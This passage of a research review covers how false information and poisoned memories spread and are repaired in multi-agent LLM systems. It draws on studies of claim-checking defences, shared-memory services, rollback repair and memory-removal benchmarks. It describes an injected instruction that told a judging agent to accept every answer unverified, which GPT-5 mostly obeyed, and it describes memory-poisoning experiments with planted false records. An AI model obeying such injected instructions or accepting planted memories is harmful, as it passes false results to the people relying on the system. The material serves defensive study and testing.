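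| An order to trust blindly | 0% |

The shared message pool explains much of the difference between the effects of removed and false information. If a message lacks a requirement, an agent that notices the gap can probably find the requirement in an earlier message. A message containing false information looks complete, so the agent has little reason to check the pool, and an agent that does find both versions still has to decide which is right. In the sales example, the analyst would probably have checked the source document if the entry had been blank, but did not check it when the entry read "105,000 units sold".

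According to Jia and colleagues, GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-V3 because it compared the information it received with the original task. MetaGPT's structural safeguards, such as retries and cross-checks, responded to false information in 42.2% of tasks with GPT-5 and in 5.5% with DeepSeek-V3.

GPT-5, the stronger model, did much worse than DeepSeek-V3 when the fault was in the checker's own instructions. In Table-Critic, the injected instruction told the judging agent to accept every answer without verification. GPT-5 mostly obeyed, and the system still solved only 6.3% of its solvable tasks. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction, and the system still solved 70.6%. A repair procedure that relies on a checker should therefore protect the checker's prompt as carefully as it protects the store.

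The study's rates are limited in what they can show. *O* is 100% for reasoning-based responses to false information in all three systems, although most of MetaGPT's tasks then failed. The labels probably counted acceptance as a response, since the list of observed behaviours includes fully accepting the misinformation. When *O* is 100%, *S* equals the robustness score, so it adds no new information.

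Second, each task had only one clean run, so the scores include ordinary variation between runs. This matters most for Camel, which solved 33% to 38% of its tasks in the clean runs and scored about 67% when information was missing.

### Whether errors become harder to correct

If a correction gets weaker the longer a team has relied on an error, speed matters even more than the count of derived records suggests. *From Spark to Fire* calls this growing resistance "consensus inertia" and supports it with a count of polluted rounds:

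| Intervention at step | Agent targeted | Polluted rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
| 4 | Quality-assurance engineer | 2.9 |
| 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

Elapsed time alone would produce these numbers. The measure counts the erroneous context that agents produced *before* the intervention, so a later intervention can only increase it. If the error polluted one round per step after the first, the counts would be 1, 3 and 5. The measured counts rise more slowly than that, and they don't measure how agents reacted to the correction. The targeted agent also changes between rows.

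An experimenter could test resistance by sending the same correction to the same agent at steps 2, 4 and 6, then comparing how often the error was gone a fixed number of steps after each correction. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* offers somewhat better evidence that delay matters, because 15 true records prevented more takeovers of its stores when they arrived early. But late corrections can still work, as they did in the network with a fabricator when every agent received them directly.

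### Detection without blocking

*From Spark to Fire* also tests software that stops false claims from passing between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. In its strictest mode, it also checks every uncertain claim against outside evidence. If a claim is false, the software holds the message and returns it to its author with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a limited number of failed attempts, it drops the claim and sends the rest of the message.

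The experimenters then disabled one part at a time:

| Version | Final output free of the false claim | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |
| Detection without blocking | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| Blocking without detection | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Detection and blocking of whole messages | 40.0% | 11,663 |

Detection alone used almost five times as many tokens as no defence and achieved practically nothing, since the difference between 3.1% and 2.2% is small enough to be chance. In separate tests with authoritative-sounding claims, 77% to 100% of runs ended clean when all parts were working. The software drew on a knowledge base the experimenters had built, so it may do worse on claims nobody has prepared evidence for.

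Blocking a whole message also removes content that the other agents need to finish their work. AGrail, an existing guard that the experimenters adapted for comparison, replaced each suspicious message with a placeholder. It kept the false claim out of 79% of final outputs, but only 11% of runs produced an output that was both clean and usable. The strict version of the claim-by-claim software kept the claim out of 94% of final outputs, and 93% of runs produced a clean and usable one. Studies of blocking should therefore report completed tasks as well as infections.

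For a shared store, the equivalent is to hold the false record and any records derived from it while agents continue with everything else. Holding only the false record may be useless if an agent has already read it, as the assistant in the smart-home service had read the bad schedule.

### Getting the correction into the store

A correction can also fail because the store rejects it or readers don't see it in time. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested for both failures in MemClaw, a commercial memory service for teams of agents. Some of the researchers work for the company behind MemClaw. Their test program, ArgusFleet, used scripted writers and readers instead of language models, so the results describe how the store behaves, not whether agents would believe what they read.

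ArgusFleet wrote eight facts one at a time and searched for each immediately afterwards. The facts became visible after a median of 0.83 seconds and a maximum of 1.97, about as long as the search itself takes. An earlier schedule that wrote all the facts before searching for them gave delays of tens of seconds, but most of that was the program's own waiting time. An experimenter who times a correction should therefore start reading as soon as the write finishes.

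In a larger test, 117 of 120 searches by members of the same team found the new fact within 30 seconds. Margalit and colleagues attribute the three misses to similar facts that ranked higher in the search results.

A correction has to appear and replace the old fact. When the service accepted two contradictory facts, the newer one replaced the older in all 90 cases, within about six seconds. But the service had a serious weakness, because it refused 206 of 400 writes as duplicates before checking them for contradictions. Some of these refusals came from repetitive wording in the test, so the rate for real corrections is unknown.

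In the sales example, a duplicate filter might discard the correction as a copy of the error, because "10,500 units sold" is almost the same text as "105,000 units sold". Editing the existing record avoids this problem if the store allows it. In either case, the experimenter should read the entry back and keep it on hold until the old version has stopped appearing.

### Finding derived records and redoing the steps

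A full repair then has to trace the error forward through everything that used it. An August study by a different team from the one that annotated failed runs, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, automates this for a single agent with a lasting memory. Their method, dependency-guided rollback repair, starts from a failed run and a list of the faulty memories, which some other system has to supply. It has five stages:

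1. **Build a graph.** The software links memories, claims, plans, tool calls and answers according to what each one cited or produced.
2. **Trace the effects.** It follows those links forward from the faulty memory. A step that merely came later does not count as affected.
3. **Look for other support.** It keeps an affected item if at least one unaffected source also supports it.
4. **Plan the repair.** It deletes the faulty memories, isolates some derived ones, and picks the affected steps that could have influenced the final answer.
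5. **Replay.** It redoes those steps in their original order from the repaired memory and always writes a new final answer.

The third stage is lenient because it can keep a plan that is only partly supported by sound sources. For example, if a travel plan sets both a destination and a budget, one sound source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan, even if the budget came from the faulty memory.

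The rule for isolating derived memories is also narrow, because it covers only unsupported memories that repeat a telltale detail of the fault, such as a number or a date. In the sales example, neither D1 nor D2 contains "105,000", so the software would have to repair them by replaying the steps that wrote them.

The method also depends on a complete log, because records beyond a missing link can't be traced. MemClaw preserved the links in all 50 chains of four records that Margalit and colleagues wrote, but their program had supplied each link. With real agents, either the agents or the software that runs them must record what they used.

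Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, mainly with GPT-4o. They measured *recovery*, the share of cases in which the repaired run gave the right answer. They then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the last question again. *Recurrence* is the share of recovered cases that failed this second test. Multiplying recovery by one minus recurrence gives a rough estimate of the share of cases that were right both times.

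| Repair method | Recovery | Recurrence | Right both times | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories used in the affected steps | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Dependency-guided repair that replays every step it can | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

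Among the main methods, dependency-guided repair gave the most correct answers immediately, but repairs planned by a language model lasted slightly more often. Replaying far more of the run produced lasting repairs most often, but took more than four times as many model calls. The comparison also depends on the model. By the same calculation, dependency-guided repair scored 67% and model-planned repair 66% with Gemini-3.6-Flash, compared with 62% and 49% with Qwen3.6-27B.

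Most of the recurrence came from stale memories, which are old facts that an update should have replaced. The method recovered 94.1% of these cases, but the error came back in 78.1% of the recovered ones, probably because the failed update had left the store without the new fact. During the repair, the agent could still find that fact in the conversation, but the fresh agent had only the repaired memory, from which the old fact had been removed, perhaps without a replacement.

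The benchmark provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories. The software found 143 derived memories that the faults might have affected, classified 141 of them as independently supported, and isolated none. The repairs therefore consisted mainly of deleting the known faulty memories and redoing steps.

### A case in which deletion was not enough

In one example from a further test of 50 harder cases, removing every false memory did not restore the correct answer. The agent had to name a button that appears after someone opens an article in an office system. The correct label was "Attach to Private Task", but three planted memories had it as "Add to Private Task". They were the raw observation of the page, a statement based on it, and a short note of the answer.

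The repair planned by a language model deleted all three, but the agent gave the same wrong answer again. The false label was probably still in earlier steps of the run, which the agent reused. Clearing the whole memory produced a different wrong answer, "Edit", because the agent had also lost useful information.

Dependency-guided repair also deleted the three memories, but it discarded the claims based on them and looked the page up again. The agent then answered correctly and stored three corrected memories. Another method redid the affected steps without deleting any false memory and also produced the right answer. In this case, redoing the steps restored the answer, but the false memories still had to be deleted to protect later tasks.

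In a similar failure, a planted memory raised one shop's price from $63.99 to $88.67, so a shopping agent recommended another shop that charged $66.95. Deleting the false price did not change the recommendation, so the agent had to run the price comparison again.

### Removing the falsehood and keeping the rest

A repair can also do damage. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents could remove harmful content from memory without losing good memories. A single agent received the harmful content in a file or a user's message and stored it. The team ran the benchmark's 310 cases once in each of 24 set-ups, which combined two programs for running agents, four memory systems and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5).

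In the repair test, the agent received a general request that did not identify the harmful memory. Averaged over the set-ups, the cases in which the content had entered the memory ended as follows:

| | All required good memories survived | Some were lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful content removed** | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| **Harmful content still there** | 6.4% | 7.3% |

The agents passed the removal check in 86.3% of cases, but the good memories survived in only 62.5%. A study that reported only removal would count as successes the 30.2% that passed the removal check but lost good memories.

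The results varied widely between set-ups. Agents using GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM passed both checks in 93% of cases in the program OpenClaw, but in 24% in Hermes. A memory system may therefore be harder to repair after the software around it changes.

Even the removal rate may be lower in a store that agents have been using. Chen and colleagues started each repair from a copy of the memory made right after the harmful content was added, before the agent had used that content in a later task, so there was no equivalent of D1 or D2 to find.

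Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, combines removal, preservation and lasting repair in one recovery score:

*RC* = HarmonicMean(*ER*, *UR*) × *RR* = 2 · *ER* · *UR* / (*ER* + *UR*) × *RR*

*ER* measures how much of the poison the repair removes, *UR* how much useful memory it keeps, and *RR* how well the store resists the poison's return. The score is zero if the repair does nothing, because *ER* is zero, or if it wipes the store, because *UR* is zero. A repair with *ER* = 0.8, *UR* = 1 and *RR* = 0.72 would score 0.64.

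That was also the best result among the seven procedures tested on Munirathinam's own benchmark, which plants 30 harmful entries in a store. The best procedure deleted everything from untrusted sources. A tool that looked for suspicious wording scored only 0.036 because the false entries read like ordinary facts.

Deleting by source would not help in the sales example, because the planted entry kept its original, trusted author. The entry most resembles harmful content inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source, the one class of poison that every automatic procedure in the benchmark failed to handle. Deleting such a memory also destroys the true information in it. Munirathinam sets these entries aside for a person to review. In the sales example, a reviewer with the source document could correct the one false figure and keep the rest.

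Most agent systems probably can't yet make the more thorough of these repairs. In their June survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues found rollback, the ability to return to an earlier state, in only 27, or about 6%. Without rollback, the experimenter has to save copies of the store before planting a fault and keep a log complete enough to redo the affected steps by hand.

### Retesting the sales store

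The experimenter should compare the repaired sales store, record by record, with the store from the paired clean run. The sales entry should read 10,500, D1 should read $210,000, D2 should no longer call for a record quarter, and every unrelated record should still be there. Searching the repaired store for "105,000" is not enough, because the search would find nothing even in the actual run, where D2 was still wrong.

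The next test is to give the repaired store to new agents that haven't seen the old conversation and ask them for the report again. A correct report from the original team would be weaker evidence, because its agents might remember the checker's warning. The test needs several runs with the repaired store and the same number with the clean store. The agents should also use the team's normal search method, which might return an old draft that a direct look at D1 and D2 would miss.

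None of this changes what has already left the system. If the publisher has sent the false report to investors, a rollback can't recall it, so the team has to send them a correction.
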